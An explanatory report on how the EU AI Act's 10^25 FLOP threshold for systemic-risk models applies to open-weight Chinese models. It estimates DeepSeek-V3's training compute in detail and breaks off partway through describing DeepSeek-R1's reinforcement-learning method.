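# Open-weight AI models near the frontier that fall below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold

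## How the EU AI Act decides which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers have heavier duties if their model is classed as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (systemic-risk model for short). The best-known test is the amount of arithmetic used in training. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

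Since December 2024, several Chinese companies have released freely downloadable models that performed close to the best available at the time but were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. By rough estimates, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (from DeepSeek), Qwen3 (from Alibaba) and Kimi K2 (from Moonshot AI) each took a third to a half of that amount. Whether the EU's stricter rules apply to such models depends on how the Act defines systemic risk and how the Commission counts computation.

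### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are also called weights. Current models have from under a billion to more than a trillion parameters. They take in and produce text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Developers measure training data in tokens, and large models are trained on trillions of them.

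Training means adjusting the parameters. The computer runs the model forward over some text to predict each next token, measures how far off the predictions were, then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change. All of this consists of additions and multiplications on numbers with fractional parts. One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. (Chip makers use a near-identical abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. The AI Act counts a total.)

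Pre-training is the long first training run, over trillions of tokens, that gives a model its general abilities. Post-training is what developers do to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on chosen examples or using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to make similar ones more likely. If the developer publishes the finished parameters, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. In the AI Act, "open-source" is a narrower term than "open-weight".

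The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. Article 3(63) defines these partly by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of tasks, which are hard for a developer to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore give a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. That compute figure is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and every model named above easily exceeds it. The Guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

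### Capability is the legal test, compute the presumption

Under Article 51(1), a model can be classified as carrying systemic risk in two ways. Under point (a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under point (b), the Commission can designate a model by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

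The 10^25 FLOP threshold appears not in point (a) or (b) but in Article 51(2), which says when a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Exceeding the threshold is therefore evidence that a model meets point (a), but a model trained on 4 x 10^24 FLOP can also meet point (a) if it is as capable as the best models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short research note, correctly describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

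The Act also defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(65), it is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale along the value chain. A model without high-impact capabilities therefore poses no systemic risk in the Act's sense, however much damage it might do. The European Commission accepts this consequence and lets a provider avoid the stricter classification by showing that its model lacks those capabilities.

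According to the European Commission, a provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP but capable enough owes the stricter duties from the moment the model meets either point of Article 51(1), with no decision needed under point (a). (A provider, in the Act, is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) But the provider probably does not have to tell anyone. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets "the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which on its face includes a model that is highly capable on little compute. The Commission reads the duty more narrowly. In footnotes to the Guidelines it recognises only two triggers, at least until it adopts a delegated act (secondary legislation that fills in or updates a law) with further benchmarks or thresholds. These are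 crossing 10^25 FLOP and heavily modifying someone else's systemic-risk model, as a rule with more than a third of the original training compute.

A court could prefer the broader reading. For now, a developer below the threshold has an obligation in principle, but no official standard for checking whether it applies and, in the Commission's view, no duty to report. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the first route the "compute threshold condition" and presents designation as the provision for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the threshold. In practice, then, the Commission has to approach the developer.

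The presumption also puts the burden of proof on providers above the threshold. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and may cite benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The European Commission wants arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the stricter duties continue while it considers them. Safety measures do not help the provider's case, because in the Commission's view a model still poses a risk even when that risk is mitigated. Below the threshold, the Commission must make the case that a model is at the frontier.

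That case is harder to make because the European Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve, so a model that matches the leaders in January may be well behind them by December. The definition also includes no margin. Taken literally, "match or exceed" would exclude a model slightly worse than the best one. The Commission's paraphrase, being "amongst" the most advanced models, leaves room for a leading group, and whether a near-frontier model qualifies depends largely on how large that group is.

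### Counting the operations

Article 51(2) refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and fine-tuning. The European Commission draws from this the general rule that all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities counts.

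Under that rule, a developer who generates private synthetic data must count the cost of generating it, including the samples thrown away. If the developer starts from another model's weights, or merges several models into one, the compute that went into those weights counts too. Some things stay out:

- safety testing and evaluation
- research runs that taught the staff something but did not feed into the model
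- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning

Several of these exclusions matter for developers whose main training run stops at a third or a half of the threshold, because counting the excluded compute could put their total over it.

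The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run, including after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. It expects a provider below the threshold to keep tracking the model's total compute throughout. This is in slight tension with recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". If the Commission's view holds, a model can cross the threshold months after its public release.

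For the estimate itself the Guidelines offer two methods. The first works from the model's design. Total compute is the number of passes through the model during training, multiplied by the operations in one full pass, forward and backward. For what the Commission calls "some dense large language models" this shrinks to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 x P x D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. "Dense" means that every parameter is used to process every token. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition, and about four in the backward pass. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 x 10^22 FLOP.

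Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, shows what the formula gives for a large dense model. It has 405 billion parameters, and the usual figure for its training data is about 15.6 trillion tokens. Then

6 x (4.05 x 10^11) x (1.56 x 10^13) ≈ 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP,

or nearly four times the threshold. The token count is the softer of the two inputs, but the classification does not hang on it: with that many parameters the total passes 10^25 at about 4.1 trillion tokens, so the usual figure would have to be almost four times too high before Llama 3.1 405B dropped out of the presumption. Post-training could only add to the sum.

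The formula fails for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Putting the full parameter count in for P would overstate the compute, often by a large factor, because only the active parameters do any work on a given token. That is why the European Commission confines the shortcut to dense models. A developer of any other kind has to go back to the general version (passes times operations per pass) or use the other method, which works from the hardware:

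C = N x L x H x U

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), the peak speed of one chip in operations per second (H), and the average share of that peak the chips achieved (U). One of the European Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to roughly 6.6 x 10^23 FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 x 10^23). On the same assumptions, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 H100s.

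The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation (U). Developers sometimes publish their chip-hours but seldom their utilisation, and an outsider who assumes 35% when it is actually 50% gets an estimate 30% too low. Numerical precision does not complicate the count. Under the Guidelines, all operations count equally whatever their precision, so a developer can't lower its total by training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

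Providers may use either method, or another, as long as in their best judgement the figure is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 x 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 x 10^25, which is above the threshold, and still have estimated in good faith. A provider that reports half the threshold would remain below it even with a 30% error, at 6.5 x 10^24.

### What changes for a developer in the stricter class

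Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The European Commission's FAQ lists four duties that Article 55 adds for providers of systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate their models by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the models misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

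For developers who give their models away, systemic-risk status adds much more than those four items. Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence need not keep the technical documentation, write the information for downstream companies or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The European Commission reasons that open release already provides the transparency that the exempted paperwork is meant to ensure, but reveals little about training data or copyright. All three exemptions lapse once a model carries systemic risk. A company in Hangzhou or Beijing that publishes its weights under a permissive licence therefore has to produce only two documents below the threshold, but has the same obligations as OpenAI or Google above it.

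An open-weight model gets this relief only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it without payment, and its developer publishes the weights along with information on architecture and usage. Licences limited to research don't qualify, nor do those that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. But the European Commission accepts narrow safety-related restrictions if they are proportionate.

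These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 were all released before 2 August 2025, so even a provider that accepted systemic-risk status for one of them would have until the 2027 deadline.

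In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk uses, but did not change how the Act classifies models as carrying systemic risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. Its only changes to the definitions are a rewritten "safety component" and two new terms for company sizes, so Articles 3(64) and 3(65) are also unchanged. The amendment to Article 56 removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity by implementing act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's notice, identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July and in force three days later. The National Law Review also lists the systemic-risk duties among those that the EU did not delay.

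### Why lawmakers chose compute

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) traces how they were added. The Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents member-state governments, pointed out the gap in November 2021. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed a tiered regime for what it then called foundation models. Negotiators agreed on the current tiers that December, with baseline duties for all general-purpose models, lighter duties for open-source models, and stricter ones for models with systemic risk. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which had pressed for such rules since 2021, so his account is that of a participant in the debate.

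Training compute works well for sorting models into regulatory tiers, ideally before release. Recital 112 gives the main reason: training a large model takes planning and developers allocate computing resources up front, so they can know before training ends whether the model will pass the threshold. The European Commission therefore tells providers to estimate compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. Capability is harder to use this early because developers can forecast benchmark scores from smaller runs, but can measure them only once there is a model to test.

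A compute threshold is also easy to apply. In defending its 10^23 FLOP test, the European Commission points out that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one figure that is "reasonably straightforward" to estimate, so one threshold can replace two. The same argument applies to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Multiplying the inputs takes far less work than running a battery of evaluations, and two people who agree on the inputs will get the same answer. In the same passage, the Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

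The proxy can become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dates from 2023, that tens of models were about to pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite urging from experts and EU governments. Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust the threshold by delegated act, and the Commission's General FAQ says it "must" do so when technology requires. The concern here is that the threshold covers too many models. Raising it would address that, but would put more near-frontier models below it unless the Commission also adopted a capability test.

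*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the threshold may miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure while catching compute-heavy models that hardly anyone depends on. It cites earlier work arguing that reinforcement learning and more efficient training had undermined the method before it properly took effect. It also objects to the definition itself, because many kinds of model can cause large-scale manipulation, discrimination and false output, yet these harms count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause them. That seems a fair complaint about Article 3(64), but a better measure of capability would not resolve it, because the frontier would still be the reference point. The efficiency argument depends on whether developers can get near the frontier with much less compute, and the best early evidence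 that they can is DeepSeek-V3.

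## DeepSeek-V3: how mixture-of-experts training stayed under the threshold

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Anyone could download the weights, but the licence prohibited military use, harm to minors and a few other applications (DeepLearning.AI, *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's shortcut estimates training compute as 6 x P x D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Counting all the parameters gives six times the 10^25 FLOP threshold, while counting only the active ones gives a third of it. The lower figure is close to the truth because the model's layers process each token with only the active parameters.

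### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention combines information from different tokens in the text, and the feed-forward network then processes each token separately. By this stage, each token is a list of numbers (7,168 of them in DeepSeek-V3), which the network multiplies by large grids of parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them.

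The routing in a mixture-of-experts model develops during training, along with everything else. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as chemistry or French, despite what the name suggests.

For each token, the router works as follows. It stores one list of numbers per expert, multiplies the token's own numbers by that list and adds up the products, which gives a score for how well the token and the expert match. A further function turns the scores into values between 0 and 1. The layer keeps the few highest scores and sets all the others to zero. Only the experts with non-zero scores process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together, each weighted by its score:

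h = u + (g_1 x E_1(u)) + (g_2 x E_2(u)) + ... + (g_N x E_N(u))

Here u is the token going into the layer, h is the token coming out, E_i(u) is the output of expert i, and g_i is that expert's score after the cut. If the layer keeps 8 of 256 scores, the other 248 terms are zero and the computer never calculates them.

Early mixture-of-experts models had 8 or 16 large experts and sent each token to one or two. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) of DeepSeek argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that this wasted parameters in two ways. An expert that handled a large share of all tokens had to cover unrelated material, and several experts ended up storing the same common knowledge. The team therefore split the experts into smaller ones and used more of them per token. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 allows about 4.4 billion for the same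 amount of arithmetic. They also had a few shared experts process every token, so that the others need not all store the common knowledge. At a small scale (2 billion parameters), their model performed about as well as a conventional mixture-of-experts model with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation.

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, which makes them better choices still, while the rest stay nearly untrained. Engineers call this routing collapse. It also wastes hardware, because different chips hold different experts and the chips with unpopular ones sit idle. Dai and colleagues discouraged it by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. This penalty competes with the goal of predicting text, and too strong a penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek instead relied mainly on an adjustable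 bonus added to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The bonus affects only which experts the layer selects, and the weight on each expert's output still comes from the original score.

### Where the 37 billion comes from

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. The first three have ordinary feed-forward networks, and each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. A token goes through eight routed experts and the shared one. Every expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters, so the stored total is

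257 experts x 44 million x 58 layers ≈ 656 billion,

which is nearly the whole model. The experts that any one token uses come to

9 experts x 44 million x 58 layers ≈ 23 billion.

About 15 billion more parameters lie outside the experts, mostly in the attention layers, and every token uses all of them. Together with the experts each token uses, they make about 37 billion active parameters, or 5.5% of the total.

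Routing also saves computation in the backward pass, because experts that did not process a token receive no gradient from it. The shortcut of counting six operations per parameter per token therefore applies only to the active parameters.

The whole model takes part in one step, the update of all 671 billion parameters after each batch of text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives step times that imply about 63 million tokens per batch, so the full run took roughly 235,000 updates. Even at a dozen operations per parameter, those updates would take about 2 x 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the training total.

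Stored parameters require memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations doesn't include. The chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters, and tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. Communication was harder for DeepSeek because its chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules.

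Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3, 394 billion for a dense model with 72 billion parameters, and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 has about nine times as many parameters as the 72-billion-parameter model but takes about a third fewer operations per token to train.

### What the idle parameters add

DeepSeek-V3's compute savings matter to a regulator because evidence indicates that the model, with 37 billion active parameters, performs like a much larger dense model. DeepSeek's earlier tests pointed that way. Dai and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that matched a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, while using about 40% of the computation. In a preliminary run, a 145-billion-parameter version matched their dense 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the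 computation.

Work outside DeepSeek found larger savings. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) used many small training runs to fit a *scaling law* for mixture-of-experts models, a formula that predicts how good a model will be from its size, data and compute. The paper predicted a sevenfold saving in compute for one design and tested it with a model that had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. This model reached a lower training loss than a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens, and did slightly better on a range of tasks.

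*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found across 446 training runs that the best share of active parameters shrinks as models grow. If this holds for the largest models, the gap between total and active parameters should widen, making total parameter count an even worse guide to training compute.

These numbers call for caution because the experiments were far smaller than V3. The sevenfold result is for a budget of around 10^22 FLOP, a few hundred times less than V3's. A footnote in *artemium's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, called one paper's estimate of a twentyfold advantage "hard to believe" because it came from runs of at most about 4 x 10^20 FLOP. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) cites a 2022 study that concluded routed models are more efficient only up to a certain size, though that study held the dataset fixed while the models grew.

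*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) summarises recent work as showing that extra experts can mainly change the constants in the scaling laws and leave the exponents unchanged. In practice, a developer using mixture-of-experts needs less compute to reach a given ability, but still has to multiply its compute to keep improving. It can therefore train a more capable model before crossing 10^25 FLOP, but the architecture doesn't prevent it from crossing that threshold.

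### The other savings barely touch the legal count

DeepSeek also credited V3's efficiency to several other techniques. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* listed latent attention, multi-token prediction, the mixture-of-experts design and 8-bit training, and called it debatable which contributed most to what the model learned from its compute. Most of these techniques save money or memory but leave the number of operations about the same, so they do little to keep a model under the AI Act threshold.

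Multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory. When a model writes text, it stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them for each new one. DeepSeek trained the model to compress them into a much shorter list. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 keeps about 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. This makes the finished model cheaper to run, especially on long documents, but has little effect on the number of operations in pre-training.

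The second technique, 8-bit arithmetic, speeds up each operation. Most developers train with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and DeepSeek says that using it for the main calculations "theoretically doubles" their speed. The drawback is rounding error, since 8 bits can represent only 256 values. DeepSeek dealt with this by scaling small blocks of numbers separately and adding up the results at higher precision. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy relative to 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%. This saved DeepSeek chip time but did not lower the FLOP count used for the EU threshold, which ignores precision.

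Multi-token prediction uses slightly more compute per token but produces a better and faster model. An extra module, one layer deep, learns to predict the token after the next one, which gives the model more feedback from the same text. By a rough count, this adds a few per cent to the operations in each pass. Zhao and colleagues report that the module's predictions are correct 80% to 90% of the time when the model is in use, which makes it generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

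The mixture-of-experts design is the main reason for V3's low operation count. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about a tenth of the operations of Llama 3.1 405B's, and the model took less than a tenth of the chip-hours. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so most of the difference comes from V3 using fewer operations per token.

### Counting DeepSeek-V3's compute

With the active parameters, the shortcut gives

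6 x (3.7 x 10^10) x (1.48 x 10^13) ≈ 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP.

If P counts all of V3's stored parameters, the formula gives 6.0 x 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times the result for active parameters alone. The European Commission defines P as the "total number of model parameters", which works for dense models. The annex to the Guidelines never mentions mixture-of-experts models, and none of its eight worked examples is described as one. Its general method does cover them, since skipped experts perform no operations in a pass. But providers have to work this out themselves, and anyone who put the total parameter count from V3's report into the only formula provided would wrongly conclude that the model was far over the threshold.

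Even with the right P, the shortcut slightly underestimates the compute because it leaves out the part of attention whose operation count depends on the length of the text. That part is under 1% of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, but it is a larger share for V3, which has far fewer active parameters. Zhao and colleagues give 250 billion operations per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, about 13% above the 222 billion from the formula. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP, which is probably the best single estimate for pre-training.

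The hardware method starts from the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for the whole of V3's training, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. With the peak speed and the 50% utilisation from the Commission's H100 example, V3's total is

(1.0 x 10^10) x (9.89 x 10^14) x 0.5 ≈ 5.0 x 10^24 FLOP.

This is a third higher than the estimate from the architecture, mostly because 50% utilisation is too high. Zhao and colleagues put V3's utilisation at 38.9%, or 43.7% counting the half of the attention calculation that a model can skip because tokens don't attend to later ones. Utilisation fell short partly because the H800's slow links forced DeepSeek to devote part of each chip to moving data. At 38.9%, the hardware method gives 3.9 x 10^24 FLOP.

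The hardware and architecture estimates may not be independent, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek's engineers appear to have calculated utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token (1,540 tokens per chip per second times 250 billion is 385 trillion, the figure they report). If so, the hardware estimate is the architecture estimate plus a little for later training stages. An independent check would need readings from the chips themselves.

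The choice of peak speed matters more than the choice of utilisation. A chip has a different peak speed for each number format, and 989 trillion operations per second is the 16-bit figure. Much of V3's training ran in 8-bit, where the theoretical peak would be about twice as high if DeepSeek is right that speed "doubles". The Guidelines call for the hardware's "peak theoretical performance" without naming a precision. Since precision does not affect the count itself, a careful reader could easily pick the higher figure. At 1,978 trillion operations per second and the same 50% utilisation, V3's total is 9.9 x 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% below the threshold.

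| Method | Main inputs | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, all stored parameters | 671 billion parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 6.0 x 10^25 |
| Shortcut, active parameters | 37 billion parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 x 10^24 |
| Operations per token from Zhao and colleagues | 250 billion operations, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.7 x 10^24 |
| Hardware, 16-bit peak, reported utilisation | 989 trillion per second, 38.9% | 3.9 x 10^24 |
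| Hardware, 16-bit peak, Commission's assumption | 989 trillion per second, 50% | 5.0 x 10^24 |
| Hardware, lower 8-bit peak from *artemium's shortform* | 1,400 trillion per second, 40% | 5.6 x 10^24 |
| Hardware, doubled 16-bit peak | 1,978 trillion per second, 50% | 9.9 x 10^24 |

The highest hardware figure is wrong because it combines the peak speed at one precision with a utilisation rate drawn from experience with another. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation should give the operations the chip actually performed each second. V3's chips performed about 385 trillion, which is 38.9% of the 16-bit peak or 19.5% of the 8-bit peak, so either pair gives the same answer. A sentence in the Guidelines requiring both numbers to refer to the same precision would fix the error.

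The mistake is avoidable for V3 because DeepSeek published its token count and anyone can read the active parameters off the downloaded model. It would be harder to avoid for a closed model whose developer disclosed only chip-hours. Without a utilisation figure, an official outside the company could estimate anywhere from 4 x 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP from the same chip-hour count.

The rest of V3's training added little compute. Of the 2.788 million chip-hours, DeepSeek spent 2.664 million on pre-training, 119,000 on extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 on post-training. The last two stages add about 0.2 x 10^24 FLOP, assuming the same number of operations per chip-hour as in pre-training. DeepSeek also used its own earlier models to write some of the fine-tuning data, and the Commission would count the compute used to generate that data if it is private. DeepSeek did not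 publish the amount. But generating text needs only forward passes, at roughly 80 billion operations per token. Pushing V3 over the threshold would have taken more than 70 trillion generated tokens, about five times the pre-training data.

Outsiders have to take only one input on trust, the 14.8 trillion training tokens. At 250 billion operations per token, V3 would have needed 40 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so DeepSeek would have had to understate its data by a factor of 2.7. Some indirect evidence suggests it did not. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a standard rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which suggests 13.4 trillion tokens for a model with 671 billion parameters. From that token count, its formulas predicted 2.9 x 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours. The rule comes from dense models, and applying it to stored parameters is debatable,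 so this shows only that DeepSeek's figures are plausible.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The most quoted number about DeepSeek-V3 is its training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on its cluster of 2,048 H800s, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The figure covers only pre-training, the extension to longer texts and post-training.

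DeepSeek's report states that its training cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, data collection and cleaning, and the difference between renting chips by the hour and buying a cluster. People still repeated it as the price of building the model, and some compared it with rivals' total spending, which includes all of these costs. This comparison is unfair to the rivals, because every developer's final run costs less than its whole programme.

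The narrower claim, that V3's final training run was cheap, holds up better. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicted a cost of $2.9 million, about half of what DeepSeek reported, but nearly all of the gap comes from its lower assumed price per chip-hour. It concluded that the architecture does not "somehow evade previous scaling laws". Comparing V3's chip-hours with those of Llama 3.1 405B is also fair, since both figures describe a final training run. V3 took about a tenth as many chip-hours to train as Llama, the dense open-weight model nearest to it in performance. The published figure does not show how much DeepSeek spent learning how to do this.

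The dispute matters less for the AI Act than its prominence suggests. The Commission does not count research runs that only taught the staff something, so even if DeepSeek used a hundred times as much compute on experiments as on the final run, V3's cumulative training compute would stay the same. The omission does matter for estimating how many other companies could do this, because the threshold measures the compute needed to train a model with a known method, and much of the effort that produced V3 went into finding that method.

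### V3 against the best models of December 2024

DeepSeek compared V3 with other models on about twenty benchmarks and ran the tests itself. The table shows the scores on six of them as percentages. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests across many academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for school pupils. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix real bugs in software projects. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

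| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 9.3 | 23.3 | 16.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 38.8 | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 38.2 | 17.1 | 28.4 |

V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU and beat it on the other benchmarks here, with a tenth of the training compute. It also beat GPT-4o on five of the six, often by a wide margin, but GPT-4o was well ahead on SimpleQA, which mostly tests how many facts a model has stored. DeepSeek tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had since updated.

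Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat V3 on MMLU-Pro, science questions, software repair and factual recall, and clearly lost only on competition mathematics. In December 2024, V3 had a good case for being counted as a model with high-impact capabilities if that means being in the leading group, but it fell short if that means matching the best model in every area. The gap was widest in software repair, one of the abilities that matter most for practical use.

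DeepSeek's comparison also left out OpenAI's o1, then the strongest model on mathematics and science. OpenAI had released o1 earlier the same month, having trained it by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. V3 had received little training of that kind in its 5,000 chip-hours of post-training. DeepSeek closed much of the gap within weeks, starting from the same V3 base model.

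## DeepSeek-R1: capability added by reinforcement learning

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the model. R1 has the same architecture and size as V3 because DeepSeek made it by applying a different kind of post-training to V3's pre-trained base model. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), which DeepSeek posted that month and later expanded, describes the method. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account in September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025).

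### Training on answers that software can check

Post-training usually relies on people, who write example answers or rank the model's attempts. For R1, DeepSeek collected about 80,000 questions that a program can mark: 26,000 in maths, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in the sciences and 15,000 logic puzzles. In maths the program compares the final answer with a stored one, and in programming it runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because software can't easily tell whether one is correct.

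Training repeats a short cycle thousands of times. In each step the model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each. The checking program gives every answer a reward for being correct and an equal one for setting out its reasoning in the required format. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

A_i = (r_i - mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

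Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its advantage, or how much better it did than the group. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about -0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the problems have to be ones it solves only some of the time.

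The update changes the parameters to increase the average, over all the answers, of

min(p_i x A_i, clip(p_i) x A_i) - β x D_i

The ratio p_i is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. Training rewards the model for raising p_i on good answers and lowering it on bad ones. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 - ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much the model can gain from any one answer. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a loose limit, because a tight one would have cancelled the learning signal from many tokens. D_i measures how much the model differs from an older copy of itself, and β is small (0.001).

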